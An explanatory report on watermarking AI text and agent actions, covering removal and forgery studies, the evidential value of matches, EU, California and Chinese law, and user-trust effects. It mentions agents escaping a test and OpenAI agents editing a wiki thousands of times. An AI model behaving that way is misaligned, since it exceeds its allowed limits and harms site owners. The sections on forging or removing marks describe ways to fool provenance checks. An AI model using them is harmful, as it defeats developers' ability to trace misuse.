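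Within a week of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, a tool that its makers said could remove the watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Watermarks Without Verification* found no published evidence that it worked. A proper test needs Anthropic's detector, which was not available at the time. A tool that only deleted hidden characters would not affect Claude's watermark, which does not use them. A tool that rewrote the text might well remove the watermark, as might an ordinary chatbot asked to do the same.

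A failed attempt to remove a mark that identifies a customer can be worse than a successful one, because the detector may then read another customer's number. *Look It Up* (2026) tested a text watermark that carries a message, and let an attacker change up to a tenth of the tokens. The mark held up fairly well when the attacker deleted or lightly paraphrased words. Inserting words was more likely to make the detector read the wrong message.

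#### Missing steps in an agent's log

Marks in an agent's actions have to remain detectable when parts of the log are missing. Ji and colleagues deleted 30 per cent of the steps from their ToolBench logs. Using the version that relies on exact tool names, they still detected the mark in 81 to 93 per cent of the logs, depending on the model. Using the version that groups tools by meaning, they detected it in 45 to 59 per cent. When they also renamed the tools, detection fell to 3 to 8 per cent for the exact-name version and 21 to 34 per cent for the meaning-based version.

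Missing steps reduced recovery more for longer identifiers. Ji and colleagues also ran AgentMark's published code on these logs. It recovered a 16-bit identifier from 97 per cent of the complete logs and 88 per cent of those with missing steps. For a 64-bit identifier, the rates were 77 and 36 per cent. To give each of a billion users a unique identifier, a developer would need a length between these two.

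*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a mark called AgentAnchor on 50 simulated household tasks. The mark's eight-bit identifier can distinguish 256 agent owners. The researchers counted how often the verifier could confirm the mark of an owner named in advance, and how often it could identify the owner without being given a name. They also combined the logs into ten groups of five.

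| Change to the log | Named owner confirmed (of 50) | Owner identified (of 50) | Owner identified from five logs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 37 | 10 |
| Observations translated into Spanish and back | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Observations moderately paraphrased | 44 | 23 | 10 |
| 30% of steps missing | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Steps in random order | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Session number missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

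Combining logs helped a great deal. Damage rarely led the verifier to the wrong owner. It identified the wrong one in eight of 2,970 cases across all the tests of altered single logs, including some on a simulated shopping site.

#### A mark that users have less reason to remove

Han and Hashimoto suggest that people remove marks partly because the marks are good at identifying individual texts, so they designed one that identifies them poorly. The model writes a complete answer, and the software uses the key to class the whole answer as green or red. It releases every green answer but, in one of their settings, only 37 per cent of red ones. When it rejects an answer, the model writes another.

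If half of the model's answers would normally be green, about 73 per cent of the released ones are. One green text is very weak evidence that the model wrote it, since half of all unmarked texts are green too. But if 60 per cent of the texts in a large collection are green, the model probably wrote about 43 per cent of the collection, because (60 − 50) ÷ (73.1 − 50) = 0.43. A school authority could use this mark to measure how many essays come from AI without accusing any student, but it would not help a company trace a single attack.

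### Forging a mark

An attacker can sometimes learn which words a text watermark favours without discovering its key. In a case study of the green-word watermark, Li and colleagues found that the detector accepted 98 to 100 per cent of the texts produced by one forgery method, but only 47 to 64 per cent were both accepted and well enough written to pass the quality check. The method used the model's probability scores for individual words, which a developer could withhold. Rahaman and colleagues cite an earlier attack on text watermarks that cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average.

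A forger may not need to learn the preferences. *DualGuard* (2025) describes attacks that add harmful content to a marked text. If the watermark survives the edit, the detector still attributes the result to the original model. If developers make the mark tolerate more editing, they also give forgers more room to change the meaning. A digital signature on the exact text would expose the change, but it would also fail after a harmless edit, such as a corrected comma.

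#### Learning from an agent's past sessions

Websites, tool providers and other intermediaries see an agent's actions and might keep records of them. Suppose an agent has just found an empty cupboard and would normally try the table or the drawer equally often. If the key favours the drawer in this situation, an observer with enough logs will notice that the agent keeps choosing it. The observer can then imitate the mark by choosing the drawer in a fabricated log, without knowing why the agent preferred it.

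Rahaman and colleagues tested whether this would work on household tasks in ALFWorld. They marked the same agent logs with different kinds of key. For each kind, a simulated attacker studied up to 200 marked logs to learn which actions the mark favoured in each situation, then altered 50 unmarked logs to match. As in SeqWM's test, the verifier accepted a log only if the owner's key fitted it better than all the random keys, of which this test used 999.

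The table shows the results after the attacker had studied 200 logs. "Accepted" means the verifier confirmed the mark of the owner the attacker was trying to frame. "Attributed" means the verifier picked out this owner from 256 candidates without being given a suspect.

| What the key depended on | Genuine logs accepted (of 50) | Forgeries accepted (of 50) | Forgeries attributed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
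| The step number and recent actions, as in AgentMark | 48 | 17 | 8 |
| The preceding actions, as in SeqWM | 47 | 9 | 4 |
| The general type of the agent's recent observations | 45 | 41 | 21 |
| The same, plus a new session number | 44 | 1 | 0 |

The third key was probably so easy to imitate because it sorted recent observations into only 64 combinations, so the attacker saw the same ones again and again. AgentAnchor fixes this by mixing a new number, which can be public, into the key for every session. In one session the key might favour searching the drawer after finding the cupboard empty, and in the next it might favour the table, so what the attacker has learned quickly becomes useless. The verifier reads the session number from the log and combines it with the secret key to work out which actions the mark favoured.

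The one forgery that still passed may have done so by chance. Rahaman and colleagues ran 672 tests with new session numbers, and at a rate of one in a thousand they could expect about 0.67 false acceptances. Their target was zero, though, and they acknowledge missing it.

These forgery rates may not apply to AgentMark and SeqWM. The researchers copied only the inputs to those systems' keys and used their own method for the rest. The attacker was also unusually well informed, because it had seen marked versions of the same tasks for which it later forged marks.

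#### What session numbers do not solve

The protection depends on never using a session number twice. When the attacker had seen logs with the target's session number, the verifier accepted 44 of 50 forgeries and attributed 25 to the innocent owner. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that the verifier or a marketplace could issue the numbers and keep a record of them. If the attacker never registered a session, the victim would have no such record, and the mark can't be read without the number.

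AgentAnchor also does not prevent someone from submitting a genuine old log as a record of a new event. Ji and colleagues found a related weakness in their own mark. Their secret way of grouping actions cut the success rate of one kind of forgery from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent, roughly the rate at which unmarked logs pass by accident. But an attacker who stitched together actions copied from the owner's real logs still succeeded 76 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model. With AgentAnchor, copied actions should not help a forger under a new session number, but they might pass under the old number unless somebody checks it against a register.

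Like AgentMark's, AgentAnchor's verifier needs the probability of each action the agent considered, and it relies on the agent's owner to have recorded these correctly. The mark also changes what the agent does, moving 38 per cent of the probability from some actions to others on average. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that marked agents work as well as unmarked ones. As with other single-key marks, anyone who holds the key can forge the mark.

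### What a match can prove

If a test wrongly matches one unrelated session in a million, a developer who checks a mark from an attack against a billion stored sessions should expect about 1,000 false matches. Even if the session used in the attack is also among the matches, one picked at random has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the right one.

The same test is strong evidence against one suspect whom investigators found independently, such as through payment records or network addresses. If that other evidence gives the suspect a one-in-a-thousand chance of being responsible, and the test always detects a real match, a positive result raises the chance to 99.9 per cent. If the investigators instead found the suspect by searching the billion sessions for the mark, running the test again adds no new evidence.

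Investigators can also shorten the list before they test. If only 10,000 sessions contacted the victim's website on the day of the attack, the expected number of innocent matches falls to 0.01.

An error rate of one in a million is stricter than the one in a hundred or one in a thousand used in most of the studies above. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that the investigator chooses the error rate by setting a threshold for the average score. With 30 scoring functions and 200 tokens, unmarked text should average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.0065. The threshold is then 0.515 for an error rate of one in a hundred and about 0.531 for one in a million.

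With the stricter threshold, the detector also misses more marked text. If the scores for marked and unmarked text followed bell curves of equal width, the 39 per cent detection rate for 200-token passages would fall to about 0.3 per cent. A developer searching a billion sessions for the source of a short text would therefore usually either miss the culprit or accuse many innocent customers.

These error rates don't account for forgery. Take the suspect with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being guilty, and suppose somebody would forge an innocent suspect's mark in one case in a thousand. A positive result then raises the chance of guilt to only about 50 per cent, however low the accidental error rate is. Before relying on a match, an investigator therefore needs to know who had the key and whether outsiders could have learned which choices the mark makes more likely.

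A mark alone can show that a text or log fits a particular key much better than chance would explain. Anthropic calls a detected Claude mark "not fully conclusive" because someone may have changed the content after Claude processed it.

The best corroboration is usually the developer's own record of the session. The mark leads the investigator to that session, and the transcript supports the match if it contains the commands that the victim logged, at the same times. Most of the 1,000 innocent matches would fail this comparison immediately. If the developer has deleted its records, a match from a large search should not be enough to ban or accuse anyone. Even a matching transcript identifies only an account, not the person using it.

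A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. Suppose investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a watermarked model wrote a 200-token message. If the detector finds the mark in only 39 per cent of the model's messages of that length, and finds nothing in this one, the chance falls only to about 38 per cent. Investigators should not clear a suspect because the mark is missing, since an abuser may have removed it.

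If careful abusers remove their marks, the abusers identified by their marks will mostly be careless, and a developer that judges its safeguards by these cases will underestimate organised misuse. Forged marks could also implicate innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 abusers leave their own marks in place, 75 remove them and 5 replace them with somebody else's. An investigator following the marks will then have 25 leads, and one in five will point to an innocent person.

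## What the law requires developers to disclose

China has required developers to put imperceptible marks in AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU and California have done so since August 2026. Older laws on privacy and deception restrict what a company may collect about people without telling them. A developer can usually obey both kinds of law, because the marking laws require only a signal that identifies content as AI-made, and they are written on the assumption that the public knows about it. A developer is more likely to face legal trouble when a mark reveals something about a user or the user's computer, especially if the developer has kept the mark secret.

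### The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, roughly the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. If the system generates audio, images, video or text, the provider must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission (2026). That deadline is probably why Anthropic, which at first marked only newly launched models, had extended Claude's text watermark to older ones by then. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

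The Act does not prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) provides more detail. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must prove their compliance by other means. The Commission lists 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic.

For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, the code requires both a signed note in the metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content. Plain text cannot hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Texts shorter than 200 tokens need no mark, and the code allows for watermarks being less reliable in texts only a little longer than that.

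A secret mark cannot satisfy Article 50(2), because people must be able to check for it. Signatories have to offer a free detector to anyone who might come across the content, although small providers may charge heavy users. For plain text, signatories may limit access to verified experts until detectors improve, as Anthropic does.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. One option in the code is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which company's detector to use. If a developer had chosen this option, someone who received a threat written by its AI could identify the developer without asking each one in turn.

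These rules do not require a developer to identify the user. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that developers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A developer therefore cannot use Article 50(2) to justify a user-level mark. It could still add one to trace misuse, but would have to justify that purpose separately under data protection law.

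Under the code, a signatory may log its system's outputs to recognise them later, but it must give users control over what it logs and how long it keeps the data. Its detection service must delete a submitted text immediately after checking it. This rule partly addresses EFF's concern that people would have to send private messages to a developer for testing.

### Agents' actions and code

The EU's marking duty covers little of what agents do. The European Commission excludes web requests and browser actions because people are not meant to perceive them. It also excludes messages that only machines read and source code, including comments that are an integral part of the code. OpenAI would therefore not have had to mark the traffic that reached Hugging Face. The Act also exempts testing before a product launch, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A court might have to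 decide whether this exemption still applies when an agent escapes from a test.

A different rule, Article 50(1), covers agents that deal with people. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. An agent that emails a hotel to negotiate a booking would have to say that it is an AI and whom it represents. A clause in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a watermark, because the hotel's staff cannot see it. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets.

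It is uncertain whether a court would enforce the second part. Article 50(1) mentions only that someone is interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. Read literally, the guidelines would also require a whistleblower's agent to name the whistleblower when it contacts a journalist, which the Commission may not have intended.

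Anthropic's "undercover mode" for its own staff predates these rules. Today, an agent that discussed a code change with a project's maintainers would have to disclose that it was an AI, but an employee who had properly reviewed the agent's text and sent it personally would not have to disclose that an AI wrote it.

### California's unique identifier

The California legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942 and amended it in 2025 through AB 853. The Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, one day after the date in the title of *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Sen. Becker's office. A further amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately.

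As amended, the act requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, as far as this is technically feasible. According to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the disclosure must convey:

- the provider's name;
- the system's name and version;
- the date and time;
- whether the system created or altered the content;
- a unique identifier.

The hidden mark must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove. The act exempts text, so it does not cover an agent's messages or commands, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the act cannot be the reason for Claude's text watermark. The firm wrote in August that the act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 has since removed that threshold.

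The act does not specify what the unique identifier must identify. A random number for each image would be enough, but it becomes a user-level mark if the developer records which account requested the image.

The original act dealt with this risk by barring developers, with some exceptions, from retaining "personal provenance data" from files that people submitted to their detection tools. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the term covered personal information and any unique device or service information that could reasonably be associated with a particular user.

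SB 1000 dropped the term and set new limits. A developer's verification tool may not show personal information found in a file unless the person it concerns has expressly consented. Before consenting, that person must be warned that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation. The developer also may not collect or use personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they submit, beyond what it strictly needs to comply.

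These limits apply to the tool and do not expressly stop a developer from linking identifiers to accounts in its own records and looking one up when it finds an image elsewhere. However, California's general privacy law defines personal information broadly enough to include a number that a company can reasonably link to someone. The tool might therefore be barred from showing an account-linked identifier, even though the act is meant to let people check a file's origin. Developers can avoid the problem by numbering files without recording who requested them, but no court has decided whether they must.

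The EU and California rules share a basic approach, and Sen. Becker's office quotes the chairs of the working group on the EU code as calling them "aligned". But only the EU rules cover text. California requires an identifier for every file, which a developer could easily turn into the kind of creator data that the Commission tells developers not to process.

### China's labels and user records

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible label on content that might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. This hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Providers must describe their labelling methods in the user agreement and prompt users to read it, so the hidden label is disclosed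 to users. The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously removing, altering or forging a label.

A hidden label names the company, but the company's records can identify the user. Chinese rules that took effect in 2023 require providers of "deep synthesis", which includes most generative AI, to verify users' real identities. Under the labelling measures, a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record of who received it for at least six months. Chinese law thus expects providers to be able to link content to a person, which the EU's guidelines discourage.

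China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to tell people before handling their data, unless another law calls for secrecy, so it does not give companies a general right to mark people secretly. It can cover foreign companies that offer products to people in China, though Anthropic could reply that it never offered Claude Code there.

### Reading settings on a user's device

The marking laws cover content, so they did not apply to the hidden marker in Claude Code, which put information about the user's time zone and server address into requests to the model. The closest European rule is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which is better known as the reason for cookie banners. It requires a company to get a user's informed consent before it stores information on their device or accesses information already there. In its 2019 *Planet49* judgment, the Court of Justice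 confirmed that the rule applies even if the information is not personal data.

The directive requires a company to get consent for access unless the access is solely to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

Claude Code has to read the configured server address to know where to send requests, so that use is exempt from the consent requirement. But in a 2012 opinion on cookies, the EU's data protection authorities said that a cookie with several purposes needs consent unless each purpose qualifies for an exception. By that reasoning, the exemption does not cover comparing the address with a list of Chinese companies. Likewise, the program may need the time zone to tell the model the correct date, but not to choose between slashes and dashes.

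Anthropic is unlikely to succeed in arguing that it never had access to the settings because the program read them locally and sent only a coded result. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, adopted guidelines that apply the rule to software that processes information on the device and makes the result available over a network.

Security is the better defence. The 2012 opinion accepted that a website may use a cookie without consent to detect repeated failed logins, because this protects the service the user asked for. A developer could make the same argument for detecting resellers, since fraudulent accounts and unauthorised resale use up capacity and can make a service worse for honest customers.

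But unlike a failed-login check, which protects the user's own account, the marker mainly protected Anthropic's commercial interests and helped enforce its regional restrictions. Anthropic also kept providing the service after removing the marker, so it is hard to call it strictly necessary. In November 2025, the Commission proposed an explicit exemption for the security of a requested service, which suggests that the original wording is not entirely clear.

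### Personal data and the duty to inform

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The marker's result became personal data if Anthropic added it to an individual's account record. If the account belonged to a reseller, Anthropic could argue that it had no way to identify the reseller's customer, at least when the prompt contained no email address.

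A company also needs a lawful basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but a company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if it needs the data to pursue them and the person's own interests do not outweigh them. This is the developer's strongest ground, because the GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. It also helps the developer that the marker collected very little data. However, regulators consider what users would reasonably expect, and few would expect an apostrophe to contain a hidden code.

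Even if a company has a lawful basis for collecting data from someone, Article 13 requires it to tell them its purposes, its legal basis, who will receive the data and how long it will keep the data. Article 13 has no exception for cases where secrecy would help, but Article 14, which covers data from other sources, has one for cases where telling the person would seriously impair the purpose.

In December 2025, the Court of Justice applied Article 13 to footage from ticket inspectors' body cameras, although passengers do not hand it over themselves. A program that reads settings from a user's computer seems similar. National laws can restrict the duty to inform, for example to protect criminal investigations, but a developer cannot create such an exception for itself.

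Article 13 does not require a company to publish its detection methods. A notice that Claude Code checks the time zone and server address to detect unauthorised resale would probably have been enough. Anthropic's help page on location is unlikely to count as one, because it covers consumer products and does not mention server addresses. No European court or data protection authority is known to have ruled on the marker.

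The GDPR would also make a covert user-level mark hard to keep secret. People can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If a developer stores the session numbers it hides in a customer's texts, it should normally include them in its answer to such a request. The developer could object that disclosure would reveal a trade secret, but this does not usually justify withholding everything.

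### Deception by omission in the United States

No general federal law requires companies to disclose that ordinary content is AI-generated, as Barnes & Thornburg notes. The main constraint on secret marks is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, leaving something out is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that could affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive.

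Two cases show how the FTC has applied this to software that collects information. In 2007 and 2008, the retailer Sears offered visitors to its websites $10 to install a program that would "confidentially track" their online browsing. The program also recorded the contents of shopping baskets, bank statements and prescription records, even from secure pages. Sears disclosed this only in a long licence agreement, starting at about the 75th line. The FTC alleged in 2009 that disclosing it only there was deceptive. Under the settlement, Sears had to destroy the data and include a prominent notice, separate from the licence, with any future tracking software.

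Sony BMG went further in hiding its software. Some of its music CDs installed copy protection on customers' computers without adequate notice. Part of the software was hidden, which made it hard to remove and left the computers open to attack. It also contacted the company's servers while people listened, so that Sony BMG could show them promotions. The FTC did not accept the company's legitimate aim of preventing illegal copying as an excuse. Announcing the settlement in January 2007, the agency's chair said, "Consumers' computers belong to them." Sony BMG agreed not to install such software without consent and to pay for some of the damage.

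Anthropic's marker resembles Sony BMG's software in its purpose and concealment, but it collected far less than Sears did and created no known security hole. The FTC would have to show that customers might have acted differently if they had known about the marker. Some programmers reacted angrily, which is evidence that customers might have, though the marker did not affect most of them.

A 2018 change to the Sears order helps developers. The FTC narrowed the order to exclude software that tracks only its own configuration, whether it is working properly, or how people use it. Claude Code's server address is part of the program's configuration, but the computer's time zone arguably is not.

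The order binds only Sears, and both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. The cases still suggest that developers take a legal risk if they disclose a hidden mark only in a sentence in their terms of service.

### How four designs compare

The table applies when the developer adds the mark to content on its own servers. If the developer's software also reads settings on the user's device, the ePrivacy Directive applies to all four designs. "Undecided" means no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the point.

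| Design | EU and California marking laws | China | GDPR | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert, model-level | Cannot satisfy either law, but neither expressly bans it as an extra mark | Cannot satisfy the duty to explain labels to users | Usually does not apply, because the mark contains no personal data | Deceptive only if knowing about the mark could affect customers' choices. Undecided |
| Covert, user-level | Cannot satisfy either law, and the EU's marking duty does not justify using creator data | Cannot satisfy the duty to explain labels, and privacy law normally requires notice | Probably breaches the duty to inform. Undecided for AI marks | A stronger case for deception, because the mark can expose the user. Undecided |
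| Announced, model-level | Satisfies the EU if it is reliable enough and people can check it. California also requires an identifier in images, video and audio | Satisfies the metadata rule if it includes the provider and a content number. Some content also needs a visible label | Usually does not apply | Little risk if the description is accurate and easy to find |
| Announced, user-level | The EU's guidelines advise against using creator data for marking. Whether California allows a private link to an account is undecided | Compatible with the labelling rules, and developers must already verify users' identities | Needs a lawful basis, clear notice and limited storage. Whether tracing misuse outweighs users' anonymity is undecided | Little risk if the notice is prominent and separate from the licence |

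## What hidden and announced marks have cost in user trust

A notice can keep a developer within the law, but customers may still dislike the mark and leave. In the week of August 2026 when Anthropic announced its text watermark, some customers said they were leaving Claude. The company's losses are hard to establish because most reports rely on posts and interviews rather than counts.

A mark can affect users' trust in the tool, the public's trust in work made with AI, and victims' trust that a developer will admit it when its agent does damage. It can also lower one person's trust while raising another's. For example, a mark that drives away a student who hands in essays written by Claude may reassure the teacher.

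### Cancellations after the August announcement

Business Insider reported on 14 August that dozens of people had said on X that they cancelled their subscriptions because of the watermark. It interviewed four of them, and some showed confirmations, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). One had been paying for Claude Max, which costs at least $100 a month. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. The company has the full count, but its statement came only days after the announcement, so it can't cover customers who left later.

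Three days later, Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) reported "a noticeable wave" of cancellations but gave no number. It also wrongly stated that the watermark is added only when somebody copies text from Claude's interface. The mark is actually in the words Claude chooses.

People who claimed to have cancelled gave mixed reasons. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some also cited a newspaper article about the chief executive's family, and that people regularly announce on X that they are leaving one AI company or another. In September, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026) listed the watermark alongside usage limits, restrictions on third-party agents and the lack of image generation. Even a complete count of the posts would therefore not show how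 many customers left because of the watermark alone.

### What usage and revenue figures can show

Outside estimates show no mass departure of users. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put visits to claude.ai at 950 million in August, 2 per cent fewer than in July. Visits had stayed between 947 and 969 million since May, so this was an ordinary fluctuation. Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026) gives Similarweb estimates of 1.3 billion visits to Claude in October and a 14.1 per cent rise in logins by corporate users. The October total may cover more pages than the August one, but it would still be hard to reconcile with a large, lasting loss of visitors.

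Growth can still hide losses, because new customers may have replaced those who left. Rijo reports that six-month retention among new users of claude.ai rose from 25 to 45 per cent. But anyone who had been a customer for six months by August had joined by February, and nearly all of those six months came before the announcement.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much trust Anthropic lost over the hidden marker in Claude Code. Programmers exposed it on 30 June, and visits to claude.ai peaked in July. However, Similarweb does not count people who run Claude Code from a command line, who had the most reason to be angry. The best-documented loss of users came from Alibaba's ban, but Anthropic had already barred those users.

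Revenue is a poor guide to how the marks affected user trust. *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, asks in its headline whether there was a wave of cancellations and reports that Claude Code's growth had slowed to 5.2 per cent. But its data end on 10 August, at the start of the week in which Anthropic announced the watermark. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that the company's revenue barely grew from July to September and mentions several possible reasons. Web visits had already levelled off in May, so the watermark cannot have started the slowdown.

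Cancellations by individual subscribers would hardly show up in these totals. According to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic reportedly took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $5.6 billion a month. If 100,000 people had cancelled $100-a-month subscriptions, its monthly revenue would have fallen by $10 million, or less than 0.2 per cent.

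### Why people who write their own text object

Many of the complaints came from people who use Claude to check work they have written themselves. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note to other lawyers from the law firm Holland & Hart, warns that a brief written by a lawyer and sent to Claude only for grammar may carry the same kind of mark as one that Claude drafted. In practice, the mark will often be undetectable if Claude makes only a few corrections. Ubergizmo reports a similar worry among software engineers that clients will doubt who wrote their code if Claude has reviewed it.

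Masnick points out that the EU's code of practice does not require developers to mark text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked, though Anthropic marks it anyway. He accepts that it would be hard to separate these uses from original writing, but doubts the company's explanation for applying the watermark outside the EU.

Some customers had a less sympathetic reason. According to Gizmodo, they admitted that they wanted to hide their use of AI from clients or teachers who expected human work. When such a customer leaves, Anthropic loses a subscription, but the client may be better off.

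So far, the harm to honest customers is mostly potential. Stellman (2026) noted on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still could not test a text for the mark. A freelance editor therefore cannot check a document before delivering it, but most clients cannot check it either. Students are more at risk because educational institutions can apply to use the detector. None of the August reports describes anyone who had lost work or faced an accusation because of Claude's watermark.

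Customers also disliked having no say. Etzioni (2026) pointed out in *Etzioni on AI* that nobody had asked users to agree to the mark, which is invisible to them and has no off switch. Anthropic made matters worse by announcing the mark before explaining it. On 12 August, TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* noted that the company had published neither the exact method nor a detector. John Gruber of Daring Fireball guessed that the mark might consist of invisible characters, and was annoyed that he had to guess after reading a page about how Claude marks content.

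Anthropic published its explanation on 14 August, only six weeks after programmers had found the undisclosed marker in Claude Code. Readers had to take its assurance about user data on trust. Some of the anger in August may therefore have been a delayed reaction to the hidden marker, but nobody has asked customers which of the two bothered them.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI had tried to measure this reaction three years earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had developed a text watermark for ChatGPT and had debated for about two years whether to release it. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023. Nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not, and 69 per cent expected detection to lead to false accusations. In the same month, a separate worldwide survey that OpenAI had commissioned found that supporters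 of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents four to one.

The 30 per cent figure measures intentions, and people often keep using a product they have threatened to leave. It also depends on users having an unmarked rival to switch to. In August 2026, Claude's users had one, because OpenAI's marking still focused on images and audio rather than text, according to Axios.

Claude's traffic fell by 2 per cent in August and was much higher by October. If 30 per cent of its users had halved their visits, traffic would have fallen by about 15 per cent, other things being equal. The comparison is rough, since Claude was still attracting new users and its users may differ from ChatGPT's in 2023, but it suggests that the survey overstated how much people would cut back.

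Gemini's growth is another reason to doubt the survey as a forecast. Masnick notes that Google already seemed to be marking Gemini's text in a similar way, and in the same month Ubergizmo reported that Gemini had passed a billion users. But many of them may never have heard of the mark, so this is weak evidence that they accept it. Since 2 December, the EU's marking duty has also covered older systems, which should make unmarked rivals rarer. A rival could still try to limit its watermark to Europe and advertise unmarked text elsewhere.

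### Admitting to AI use and being found out

Some experimental evidence supports customers who worry about their reputation. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. Participants typically read about someone doing a piece of work and rated how much they trusted that person. They consistently gave lower ratings to people who disclosed using AI than to people who disclosed nothing. The University of Arizona, where both researchers work, reported that trust fell by 16 per cent for a professor who graded with AI and 20 per cent for a graphic designer. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

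Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. Admitting it therefore preserves more trust only for people who are likely to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting AI use lowers trust by 15 points and being found out lowers it by 25. Someone who says nothing then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60 per cent. A watermark with a widely available detector raises that chance, so it takes away the option of hiding AI use, which many people use. In a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, covering 47 countries, 57 per cent of employees who used AI at work said they had hidden it and presented AI-made work as their own.

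Schilke and Reimann's result does not establish that a company loses less trust by announcing a mark than by being caught with one, because their participants judged people who had used AI, not companies that had monitored their customers. The participants also read about strangers in short scenarios, whereas a programmer who depends on Claude Code may keep using it despite trusting it less.

Research on advertising is closer to the developer's situation. In *Unraveling the Personalization Paradox*, Aguirre and colleagues (2015) ran three experiments on adverts based on people's social media data. More personal adverts made participants more willing to click if the company had collected the data openly, but not if it had done so covertly, because covert collection made them feel vulnerable. This supports the view that secrecy does harm of its own, but it does not show how large that harm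 would be for an AI agent, which people use by choice and often pay for.

### What non-users and victims want

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 76 per cent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people. Just over half had little or no confidence that they could tell. Together with OpenAI's worldwide survey, this suggests that a mark could increase readers' trust but reduce users' trust.

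However, readers may not trust marked work any more than before, and Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that they would trust it less. Marks might let readers trust unmarked work more, but that would be a mistake while abusers can remove marks or use models that don't add them.

These surveys concern content, and there seems to be no comparable poll on whether people want an agent's actions to be traceable or would accept a mark that leads to a user's account. Someone who wants fake videos labeled may not want an identifying number in every email an assistant sends.

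No one has measured victims' trust in developers either. Helmut Leitner, whose wiki OpenAI's agents had edited thousands of times, was still waiting to hear from the company days after the news broke. A covert mark could make such silence look worse, because a victim who later learned of the mark would know that the developer could have recognised its own agent. Developers could publish when they discovered each incident and when they told the victim, which would give a simple measure of the delay.

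### When secrecy is worth its cost

Compared with having no mark at all, a covert mark pays only if

*H* > *p* × *L*

where *H* is the harm it prevents while it remains secret, *p* is the chance that somebody exposes it, and *L* is the trust lost if that happens. To compare a covert mark with an announced one, *H* should include only the additional harm that secrecy prevents. The developer also avoids *A*, the trust it would have lost by announcing the mark, so the condition becomes *H* + *A* > *p* × *L*.

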